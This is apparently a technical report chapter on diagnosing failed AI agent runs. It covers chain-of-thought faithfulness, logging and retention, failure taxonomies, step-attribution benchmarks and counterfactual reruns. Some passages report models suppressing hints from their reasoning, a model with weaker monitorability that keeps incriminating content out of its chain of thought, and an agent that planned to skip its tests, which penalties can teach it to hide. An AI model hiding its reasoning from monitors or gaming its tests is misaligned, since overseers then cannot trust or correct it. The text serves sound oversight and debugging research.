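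Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. An investigator therefore cannot apply one model's rate to another. The rate is uncertain even for a single set of transcripts, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

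In the same study, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are usually shorter and leave out a lot. Either way, a harness that saves only the agent's final answer loses most of these acknowledgements.

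In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that omitting the hint does not by itself make a chain of thought unfaithful. A model's computation consists of a vast number of parallel operations, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava tested this explanation by generating many chains of thought for the same question. If a chain of thought omits the hint only because it can't include everything, some of the others should mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time, while two others did so less than 50% of the time. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. Incompleteness seems to explain some of the omissions but not all, at least in these small models.

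Under either explanation, investigators cannot treat a factor's absence from the reasoning text as evidence that the factor had no effect. The repeated sampling does suggest that investigators could usefully generate the failed decision several times from the saved context and read all the explanations. Each explanation would come from a new run, so it could only suggest what to test, not establish what happened in the original.

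Newer models may make this harder. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which means, roughly, that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

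These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra hides its reasons in ordinary work. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But the company had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, and it concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

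An agent's chain of thought is still valuable for what it contains. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports experiments suggesting that the chain of thought might contain enough information to monitor models in practice. METR treats the text as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as an account of the model's reasons. On that view, it should be most informative when the model could not have done the task without writing things down. A purchase that depends on twenty intermediate calculations would leave more evidence in the text than a choice the model could make at once.

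An investigator can also check a chain of thought against the rest of the record. If the stock figure is 4,000 in the context but 40 in the reasoning, the model has misread it, whatever else influenced the model. A plan written before the action is also strong evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought set out a strategy for skipping the tests it was supposed to pass, which would be hard to explain as an accident. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for such thoughts can teach it to hide the behaviour. Before drawing conclusions from a chain of thought that shows no sign of misbehaviour, investigators should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning.

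If nothing else in the record confirms a reason given in the chain of thought, that reason is a hypothesis, which the investigator can test by rerunning the agent from a saved copy.

### What a full record costs

Complete contexts take up far more space than ordinary logs because each step's context repeats most of the one before. Suppose a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The new text totals 100,000 tokens, but the 50 full contexts total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million. A harness can save only the additions and rebuild each context later. But many harnesses shorten the context when it gets too long, so the harness must also log every deletion and summary. Otherwise, the rebuilt contexts would include text that had already been removed.

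The privacy risks of logging are harder to solve with better engineering. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a complete log may contain the user's whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data it retrieved and details of its access rights, which makes the log an attractive target for thieves. It may also contain passwords and access keys that passed through a tool call. Operators can remove sensitive values before storage, but this may also remove evidence. If an agent sent a parcel to the wrong customer, a log with every address blanked out cannot show where the addresses first differed. Replacing each address with a consistent code would let investigators compare addresses while hiding them from most readers.

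The same work lists other protections, including differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can single out an individual's data. This method suits statistics across thousands of runs better than the reconstruction of a single run, where the exact value may matter.

Retention limits determine how late an investigation can start. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Thirty days would be enough for the lamp order, which the warehouse manager noticed in two days. It would be too short for the opposite error, in which the feed overstates the stock and the agent orders nothing. If the product took three months to sell out, the record of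 the first wrong figure would have been deleted about two months before anyone found the empty shelf.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping records for a default period and extending it when an incident needs further investigation. They recommend longer storage from the start for agents that make purchases, help with financial decisions or handle other risky tasks. The wholesaler could also keep version numbers, permissions and order quantities for years, since they take little space and contain hardly any personal data, and delete the full contexts much sooner. After three months, the engineer would no longer have the text that the model read, but could still see which morning the orders stopped and which release of the feed was running.

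## Locating the step where a run went wrong, from 2025

A complete record of a failed run may hold hundreds of thousands of words, and someone has to find the part that explains the failure. From 2025 onwards, researchers studied this task systematically, first sorting failures into types and then trying to build programs that identify the step where a run went wrong.

### Sorting failures into kinds

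The best-known classification is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers teams of agents that divide a task between them. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST organises 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes, and a language model labelled the traces. The modes form three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes:

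- System design issues include agents that violate their task or role, and runs with no condition for stopping.
- Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, as when one agent ignores another's input or restarts the conversation.
- Task verification covers checks that the team left out or got wrong.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone will not remove all of these failures. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare a team of agents to an organisation, which can fail badly if its structure is flawed, even when its members are capable. Counting failure modes is not enough to establish their conclusion. The direct test is to change a team's design while keeping the same model, and see whether the failures become rarer.

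MAST's failure categories have held up better than its figures for how often each mode occurs. *Maat* (2026) omits those figures because the percentages in the latest revision of MAST differ from those in earlier drafts. However, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the modes, including loss of conversation history, assume that the agents share one process, and it finds no counterpart for them in teams where each agent keeps its own context.

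An investigator who finds one of these modes in a failed run still needs to show that it caused the failure, because successful runs can contain the same modes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs and found that incorrect verification best distinguished them. With the model Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

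In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied three coding agents that each work alone. For each agent, they sampled 40 runs, about 10 of them successful, for a total of 120 trajectories and 2,822 steps. They sorted the agents' actions into eight categories, such as exploring files, writing a fix and running tests, and searched for recurring sequences of four actions. They also labelled how each thought, action and result related to the next.

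Failed runs tended to repeat an identical action without following it up, or to produce fixes without testing in between. Actions seldom contradicted the thought before them, but such mismatches were strongly associated with failure. These patterns are useful as warning signs but weaker as explanations, because a very hard bug could cause both the repetition and the failure. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled only connections between neighbouring steps, since distant ones are hard to label consistently. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover early errors that surface only much later in the run.

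### Defining the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made finding the responsible step a problem with a definite answer. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs with the agent responsible, the decisive step and the reason.

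The definition uses a counterfactual test like NASA's. Let Z(τ) equal 1 if a trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose that agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep every earlier step, let the later steps adjust, and call the new trajectory τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

```
Z(τ) = 1   and   Z(τ(i,t)) = 0
```

When several mistakes satisfy this condition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

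*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from the dataset that shows why that rule is needed. A team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film in tenth place and counted the eleventh instead, and at step 19 the team answered five when the correct count was six. Correcting step 16 would have corrected the final answer, but so would replacing "five" with "six" at step 19. In almost any run with a wrong final answer, the last step passes the test in the same way. The rule selects step 16, where the error began.

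The definition counts only mistakes, and this restriction matters as much as the test. Without it, an investigator could blame the first step of nearly every run for not being exceptionally good. But the restriction also makes the definition work badly for the wholesaler's lamp order. The order was locally reasonable, so a strict annotator would find no mistake anywhere in the run.

The corrected trajectory is also hypothetical, because the annotators judged what would have happened instead of rerunning the team from step 16. The definition lets later steps adjust "to ensure correctness", so it assumes that the agents would have made no new mistakes after the correction.

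### Three ways of reading a log

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the labelled step by reading the log. They tried three procedures, mostly with the model GPT-4o:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log from the beginning, decides at each step whether it contains the mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
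- **Binary search:** the model reads the log and decides which half contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions.

The table shows the results when the model was not given the correct answer to the team's task. The random row gives the results expected from guessing, and the last column is the average number of tokens for one Magentic-One log.

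| Method | Correct agent, generated teams | Correct agent, Magentic-One | Exact step, generated teams | Exact step, Magentic-One | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% | – |
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent responsible, because judging responsibility requires comparing what several agents did. It was the worst method for finding the step where the run went wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to models' difficulty retrieving one detail from a long text. On the short logs, all three methods located the step less often than guessing would. Giving the models the correct answer raised accuracy on those logs to 25.5% for the step-by-step method and 24.0%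 for binary search, but the best result on the Magentic-One logs was 8.8%, or about five runs out of 58.

Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. The combined method found the step in 12.3% of Magentic-One runs but used 149,177 tokens per log.

Better models have helped some procedures more than others. Deng and colleagues repeated the three procedures on all 184 runs with three models from 2026. Binary search now found the exact step in 31.5% to 37.5% of runs and reading step by step in 22.3% to 27.2%, while reading everything at once stayed between 14.7% and 17.9%. Binary search cannot recover from an early error, because a model that chooses the wrong half at the start discards the half containing the labelled step.

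### Checking each step against explicit rules

These procedures rely on the model to notice a mistake unaided. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, give it a list of concrete discrepancies to work from. Their program processes a failed run as follows:

1. It converts the log into a common format, because different agent systems log their runs differently.
2. It derives general constraints from the tool schemas (the formal descriptions of what each tool accepts and returns) and from the operator's written policy, if there is one. For a shop's agent, one such rule might be that it can cancel only orders that are still pending.
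3. At each step it derives further constraints from the task and from what has happened so far.
4. It checks every constraint that applies to the step. Ordinary code checks structured values, such as whether an argument is valid, and a language model checks rules that need interpretation.
5. It logs each violation with the step number, the constraint and the evidence.
6. A language model reads the task, the trajectory and this log, and chooses the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. It also assigns the failure to one of nine categories with the help of a list of yes-or-no questions.

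In one example, a shop's agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx creates a constraint that counts the available options in the tool's reply and compares the count with the agent's figure. The two differ, so AgentRx logs a violation that an engineer can check in a few seconds. The model that makes the final choice may disregard a violation if the surrounding steps show that it was harmless, and it may return "inconclusive".

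The lamp order would probably pass every check, because the schema doesn't specify units and so can't be used to derive a rule about them. The right result would be "inconclusive", and the engineer would have to look outside the run.

Barke and colleagues tested the program on failed runs that they had labelled themselves, a set that now contains 170 runs from 11 settings. The labels identify several problems that need different repairs. In 33.3% of the failures on retail tasks, the decisive problem was that the agent lacked information about what the user wanted. In Magentic-One, the most common problem, at 34.1%, was that an agent misread a tool's output, and safety policies or access restrictions blocked the agent in another 20.5%.

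Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx located the step 75% more accurately than earlier methods on average, in relative terms, and assigned the category 30% more accurately than a model without its evidence. Deng and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they compared the methods on Who&When with the same three models. AgentRx reached 35.9% to 39.7% accuracy, one to seven percentage points above binary search. On 300 text runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, it did no better than the simple methods with two of the three models. The gain therefore seems to depend on the kind of run. One plausible reason is that the retail tasks have precise schemas and written policies, which provide better constraints than open-ended web research does.

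### Tracing an error to its source

A violation can appear at a step that used a wrong value from an earlier step. In the film run, the answer at step 19 is wrong, but it follows correctly from the wrong count at step 16. Several methods from 2026 try to distinguish the source of an error from the later steps it affected.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with a description of how the task should have gone. A language model writes it from the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer, without seeing the steps in between. Withholding the steps is sensible because a run can be consistent with its own early mistake, and a reader who follows the agents' reasoning may accept the mistake.

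FALAT then summarises the trajectory at several levels of detail, marks suspicious steps, and labels how each pair is related. A later step may build on, repeat or correct an earlier one, introduce a new error, or be unrelated to it. The program discards steps whose effects were corrected or never reached the final answer. It keeps up to three candidates and has the model judge whether correcting each one would have produced the right result. Finally, it compares the selected candidate with the two steps on either side, because a model that has settled on an answer tends to stick with it.

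Rafi and colleagues compared FALAT with CHIEF, an earlier method that reconstructs a graph of causes, using the same models for both. FALAT located the exact step more often in all six comparisons. Its best results were 46.0% on the generated teams and 29.1% on Magentic-One, each with a different model. The Magentic-One figure is based on only 58 runs, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

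Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, links the steps of a run before looking for errors. Some links follow from how the agents communicate, such as the link from a tool request to its result. A language model adds others wherever a later step uses earlier information. For long runs, the model reads one segment in full along with summaries of the rest. DeFA then lists suspicious steps and traces where each one got its information and which later steps relied on it. Finally, it compares the suspicious steps by whether the agent could have acted correctly at each one and whether the run would then have succeeded.

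With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7% of the 184 Who&When runs. To test what the tracing contributes, Deng and colleagues removed the connections between suspicious steps but kept the steps themselves, and accuracy fell to 40.2%. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs with or without the connections, so most of DeFA's errors come from choosing the wrong candidate.

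### Reading the record again

Who&When logs are short by current standards. The median log in the generated part has 2,400 tokens, while the median for the 50 failed runs assembled for *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is 286,000. A model given a log that long reads parts of it through search tools, and it often accepts the first plausible explanation without reading the rest.

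Their remedy, Continual Search, is a set of three follow-up prompts, each telling the model to challenge its current diagnosis and look for evidence it has not yet examined. Raj and colleagues compared these with control prompts that only told the model to reconsider. They scored the diagnoses with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false findings. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search, but only to 0.479 with the control prompts. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either kind of prompt.

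On short logs, the extra prompts did harm, lowering GPT-5.5's score on the generated Who&When runs from 0.516 to 0.437. The model had already read the whole log, and Raj and colleagues suggest that further prompts only pressured it to change a correct answer. The prompts did not always help on long logs either, as Opus 4.8 gained nothing from them in the largest third of the 50 runs.

Rereading was still a better use of money than taking a majority vote among independent diagnoses. On TRAIL, a collection of long runs, a single diagnosis by Opus 4.8 cost $1.59 per run and scored 0.482. Four rounds of Continual Search cost $3.43 and scored 0.543. A majority vote among four diagnoses cost $6.52 and scored only 0.430, presumably because the four tended to miss the same evidence.

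The follow-up prompts also helped identify failures that were not the agent's fault. Some of the 50 runs failed because the test was defective, for example because the grader did not match the instructions. Opus 4.8 recognised 5% of these cases at first and 50% after one more prompt, with no false alarms.

### Finding the step without step labels

A team could also train a program on labelled examples, but labelling them is slow. Barke and colleagues needed 62.5 hours to label their 170 runs. Most teams have plenty of runs they know failed, though, and Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues work from such runs in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026).

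Their method, SOAP, makes use of the way a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. An open model reads each step, and SOAP averages the numbers for its words into one list, or vector, per step. From the vectors of all the steps in a set of failed runs, it computes the main directions in which they vary. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so these directions mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a band of them and measures how strongly each step lies along it. If q is the average squared projection onto the band, the step's score is

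```
S = 1 / (q + ε)
```

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the usual pattern poorly gets a high score.

A late step often gets the highest score, because an early mistake leads to error messages and failed retries that look stranger than the mistake itself. SOAP corrects for this by using the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier word. For every step, SOAP averages the scores of the later steps, weighted by how much each draws on that step. It then adds a fraction γ of this average, B, to the step's own score, S, giving S + γB. In one run, the original score peaked at the final message, which restated a wrong answer. The correction moved the peak back four steps, to the step where an agent misread a program.

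The method does use some step labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues set aside 20% of the runs, with their labels, to choose the band and the other settings. On the generated teams, the method found the step in 39.2% of runs with the selected band, before the attention correction, but in only 12.7% with the strongest directions. The correction raised the selected band's result to 47.6%, but it added only about one percentage point on Magentic-One.

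The table shows the best exact-step scores beside those of the strongest competing method in the same test. Only figures in the same row are comparable. ErrorProbe works backwards from visible symptoms.

| Who&When runs | Model | Method | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated teams, 126 runs | MiniMax 2.5 | FALAT, 46.0% | CHIEF, 37.3% |
| Magentic-One, 58 runs | DeepSeek V3.2 | FALAT, 29.1% | CHIEF, 10.3% |
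| Both together, 184 runs | GLM-5.2 | DeFA, 52.7% | ErrorProbe, 43.5% |
| Generated teams, half the runs | Qwen3.5-9B | SOAP, 47.6% | ErrorProbe, 39.7% |
| Magentic-One, half the runs | Qwen3.5-9B | SOAP, 34.5% | ErrorProbe, 21.8% |

DeFA's 52.7% is the highest of these results on the full dataset. FALAT's two scores with MiniMax 2.5 average about 40% across the same 184 runs, but DeFA used a different model, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from the method. SOAP has the highest score on Magentic-One, though it was right in only about 10 of 29 test runs. Unlike the other methods, it gives no reason for the step it chooses, so an engineer has to work out what is wrong with that step.

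### Whether the labels are right

All these scores measure agreement with a label that somebody chose, and the choice can be doubtful. The three experts who labeled Who&When were each unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They had to visit websites themselves to decide whether an agent had missed something there. Many runs also contain several steps that could be blamed. Barke and colleagues counted 295 separate failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, or nearly seven per run.

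Researchers can disagree about whether to blame an error that the agents later recover from. In a run that appears in both datasets, Zhang and colleagues blamed an early step. Barke and colleagues observed that the coordinating agent got past this problem by handing the work to a different agent, and that the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. They therefore label the first failure from which the agents do not recover. This is a stricter target, but it requires judging when a run can no longer recover.

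Independent errors are harder to handle. Suppose a travel agent books the wrong date at step 4 and, for unrelated reasons, the wrong city at step 9. The definition in Who&When treats the steps after a correction as correct, so step 4 counts as the decisive error and step 9 is left out. If an engineer fixed only step 4, the agent would still book the wrong city. Rafi and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, which here includes both. But they tested FALAT against labels that identify only one step per run, and they acknowledge that their approach may be less precise when errors interact.

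Zhang and colleagues answer the objection with their labeling procedure. The rule about the earliest error gives every run a single answer. The experts discussed each uncertain label until everyone agreed, rather than taking a majority vote, and then checked one another's work. This makes the labels consistent, but three people can agree on a doubtful answer, and the final label does not record any earlier disagreement. Barke and colleagues had three people label the same 30 runs independently and report an average kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They present this as evidence that their categories are clear, though clear categories are easier to achieve than agreement on the exact step.

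Who&When Pro inserts errors into runs, so the location of each error is known, and its scoring accepts any defensible answer when there is more than one. Accuracy on this dataset is far higher. GLM-5.2 found the step in 80.3% of the text runs with DeFA, and in 69.7% when it read the whole run at once.

Run length cannot explain this difference, because runs in Who&When Pro average 7.5 steps and the generated runs in the original dataset average 8.7. GLM-5.2 succeeded on only 17.9% of the original 184 runs when it read each run all at once. Even if all of those successes were among the 126 generated runs, its success rate on them would be about 26%. The difference is probably due partly to inserted errors being easier to spot than natural ones, and partly to many of the original labels being open to dispute.

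The near misses suggest that some labels are disputable. The same method came within one step of the label in 46.7% of the original runs and matched it exactly in 17.9%. Neighbouring steps are often an instruction and its execution, or a tool call and the agent's reading of the result, and people could reasonably blame either one. In such cases a wrong prediction may not slow an engineer down.

### What this accuracy is good for

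Serious incidents usually involve long runs, where accuracy is lowest. DeFA's accuracy of 52.7% falls to 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps. Huo and colleagues list root-cause attribution over long trajectories among the field's open problems. At present, these methods are not accurate enough to justify disciplining a supplier or rewriting an agent solely because a program identified a particular step as the cause.

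A program can still narrow down where to read first. On Magentic-One runs, FALAT came within five steps of the labelled step in 43.1% to 53.4% of cases, depending on the model. Random guesses would come that close about 31% of the time in a run of 32 steps, the median length. The elaborate methods lose much of their advantage at this tolerance, since GPT-4o had already reached 43.1% in 2025 by reading each log once. An engineer who only needs the approximate location can start with a single cheap reading by a model and save the costlier methods for runs where neighbouring steps would require different repairs.

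The results are more reliable across many failures than for any one of them. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the part of Magentic-One that made the most decisive errors, although they were often wrong about individual runs. That may be enough for a team deciding which component to improve first. But while errors in different directions cancel out over many runs, a consistent bias does not. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that scores that treat each step separately tend to select late steps. A method with this bias will also attribute too many failures to the agent that writes the final answer.

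The most practical test is whether the diagnoses lead to better agents, and it does not depend on the disputed labels. Deng and colleagues ran this test with Trace2Skill, a system that studies an agent's past runs and rewrites its instructions for a type of task. They replaced its failure analysis with DeFA, let the system learn from 100 spreadsheet tasks, and tested the agent on 100 others. In four settings, the agent's success rate was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original analysis. The samples are modest and cover only one kind of work, but the results suggest that a large set of diagnoses can be useful even when many of them are wrong.

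For a single incident, the named step is a suspected cause. The engineer can restart the run from that step with a correction to test whether it caused the failure, which all the methods in this section leave to a model's judgement.

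## Testing a suspected cause by rerunning the agent

When an engineer reads a log and picks out a step as the cause of a failure, that choice is only a hypothesis. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred in the same run. To test the hypothesis, the engineer can do a counterfactual rerun, which restarts the run from a saved point with one thing changed. Few researchers do this. In the same study, two language-model coders classified 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored an agent partway through a run and let it continue, and the other found three.

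### An experiment on the lamp order

For the wholesaler's 3,960 lamps, the experiment has four steps:

1. Restore everything to the moment before the suspected step. Here that is just after the feed's reply entered the context and before the model chose an order.
2. Let the agent continue from there many times with nothing changed.
3. Change one thing and let the agent continue equally often. The change can be a tool's reply, an instruction, the model or even the harness, which OpenAI varied in some of its reruns after the Hugging Face incident.
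4. Compare the failure rates.

The counts below are invented. A run counts as a failure if the agent orders lamps that the warehouse doesn't need.

| Version | Runs that over-ordered | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47 of 50 (94%) | – | – |
| Feed's reply changed from 40 to 4,000 | 2 of 50 (4%) | 90 points | 76 to 95 points |
| Prompt asks the agent to order cautiously | 45 of 50 (90%) | 4 points | −8 to 16 points |

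The interval shows how far chance could have shifted the result. The textbook formula for the difference between two failure rates p₁ and p₂, each measured in n runs, is

```
(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )
```

For the corrected feed, this gives 0.90 ± 0.085, or about 81 to 99 points. The formula is unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 100%, so the table uses a method by the statistician Robert Newcombe, which calculates an interval for each rate and then combines the two.

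When rerun unchanged from this state, the agent over-orders almost every time, so the original order was not a fluke. Three of the 50 unchanged runs were correct, which gives a baseline for the other results. An engineer who tried the cautious prompt once would have a one-in-ten chance of seeing a correct run, and might mistake it for proof that the prompt works.

The comparison with the corrected feed is strong evidence that the false figure caused the over-order. It does not explain why the figure was false or test the proposed repair, which was to give every quantity a unit. To test the repair, the engineer would change the reply to "40 cases of 100 lamps" and check whether the harness or the agent converts it correctly.

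The interval for the cautious prompt includes zero, so the experiment found no clear effect. The prompt might still reduce over-ordering by as much as 16 percentage points, but even then the agent would over-order in more than three-quarters of runs, so the engineer can reject the prompt as a fix without proving that it does nothing. A different wording, or the same prompt combined with a tool for checking the stock, would need its own test.

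Fifty runs per version are plenty for a difference of 90 points, though very rare failures require far more.

### What the engineer has to restore

Restarting a run requires more than a log of its messages. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not restart runs from the published Who&When logs, so they collected new failures with a saved state, or checkpoint, at every step. For a team of agents that solves maths problems, a checkpoint contained the conversation so far, each agent's role, prompt and tools, and the model's settings. Adding checkpoints to an existing framework took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code. These agents had no outside environment to save, but most agents used in business have one.

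| Part of the state | What can go wrong if it is not restored |
|---|---|
| Files | The agent finds work left over from the failed run |
| Databases | The supplier already lists the first order, so the agent thinks the lamps are on their way |
| Clock | The agent sees that the morning order is two days late and skips it |
| Tool replies | The feed now shows the correct figure |
| Other agents | They answer with information they received after the failure |
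| Random-number generators | Simulated tool faults occur at different moments |

Leftover files alone can have a large effect on an agent's success rate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment, ChainSWE, in which coding agents worked through a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the experimenters reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier changes.

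A snapshot can be incomplete even when all the copies restored from it behave the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots at 24 points in a test environment whose tools failed at random in 5% or 20% of calls. They used a fixed script in place of a model, so that only the environment could vary. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points at the lower fault rate and 20 at the higher one. The snapshots did not record how far the program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers, so every copy started the sequence again. Once they saved that position too, the copies matched the original run at all 24 points.

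Engineers should therefore compare an unchanged rerun with the original run as well as with other reruns. Checking only the final result would not have exposed this error, because all the runs ended the same way. An exact match is often impossible with a real model. In that case, Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for evidence that restored and live runs behave alike on a chosen measure, within a margin fixed in advance.

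The edited context also has to agree with the restored environment. Suppose the engineer restarts the lamp run after the order and deletes the order from the agent's context, but leaves it in the supplier's database. The agent is then in a situation that could never have arisen, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the original failure. Restarting before the order avoids this mismatch.

### Recorded replies or live tools

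During a rerun, the harness can answer each tool call with the reply from the original run or send the call to a working tool. Recorded replies are safe and require few resources, and they preserve the feed's wrong figure even after the warehouse has corrected it. But the harness has no recorded reply if the corrected agent makes a new call, such as asking for a sales report that the original agent never requested. Live tools can answer any request, but their data may have changed, and a live ordering tool would order more lamps.

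Most experiments avoid this choice by rebuilding the environment in isolation. *VERSE* (2026) describes a replay system for coding agents that starts each replay in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computing environment) with the original version of the code. The system reruns the recorded commands and file edits, so every tool output comes from the rebuilt environment. It counts a repair only if a second replay also solves the task.

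*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds a check when rerunning agents in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop. Before changing anything, the program repeats every recorded action up to the restart point and confirms that each reply matches the original exactly. In the lamp case, the engineer could use the recorded stock figure up to the restart and simulated tools after it.

Another option is to rerun only the suspected decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that complete reruns take a lot of resources and are hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method instead edits the context at the decision point. This works well for the lamp order, where the harm follows directly from one tool call. It is less useful when a decision matters only through its effect on later steps.

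### Why temperature zero does not make reruns identical

In 2025, Thinking Machines tested how much a model's answers vary without random sampling. It sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

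The differences came from varying batch sizes, which change the order in which the server adds numbers. The order can affect the result because the computer rounds after each step. In an extreme case, it evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Investigators who use a commercial service cannot hold the batch size constant, because it depends on how many other customers are sending requests.

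Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they use the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the model ran slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, adopted the approach.

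The hardware has to stay the same as well. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change a model's responses. Customers of a commercial service control none of this, so they may not be able to replay a run exactly.

Identical output is a disadvantage when measuring a failure rate, because 50 identical reruns contain no more information than one. Exact repetition is useful for checking that the engineer has restored the state correctly, but the reruns used for the comparison should keep the original temperature and use different random numbers.

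### The earliest step that could still be repaired

Reruns also make it possible to define the responsible step without relying on an annotator. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, write a run as T = (s₁, …, sₙ, y), where the s are its steps and y is its final answer. The function 1(T) equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. R(T, j, s′) is a new run that keeps every step before j, replaces step j with s′, and lets the model generate everything afterwards. The root cause of a failed run is then step k, where

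```
k = min { j : there is an s′ⱼ such that 1( R(T_fail, j, s′ⱼ) ) = 1 }
```

In words, k is the earliest step for which some replacement leads to a correct result. Zhu and colleagues call this the root cause, but it is closer to a decisive error because the definition excludes causes outside the run, such as a missing unit in a warehouse feed.

The definition differs from Who&When's in two ways. The later steps actually take place, so nobody has to assume they would have gone well. The original step also doesn't have to be a mistake. The lamp agent's first request would qualify if the agent could have asked someone to count the shelves instead.

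Chance is another problem, because a single success satisfies the definition. Suppose 10% of unchanged reruns of a failed run would succeed. Eight reruns from an early step would then have a 57% chance of at least one success, even if the replacement had no effect. A safer rule would require reruns with the replacement to succeed more often than unchanged reruns by a set margin.

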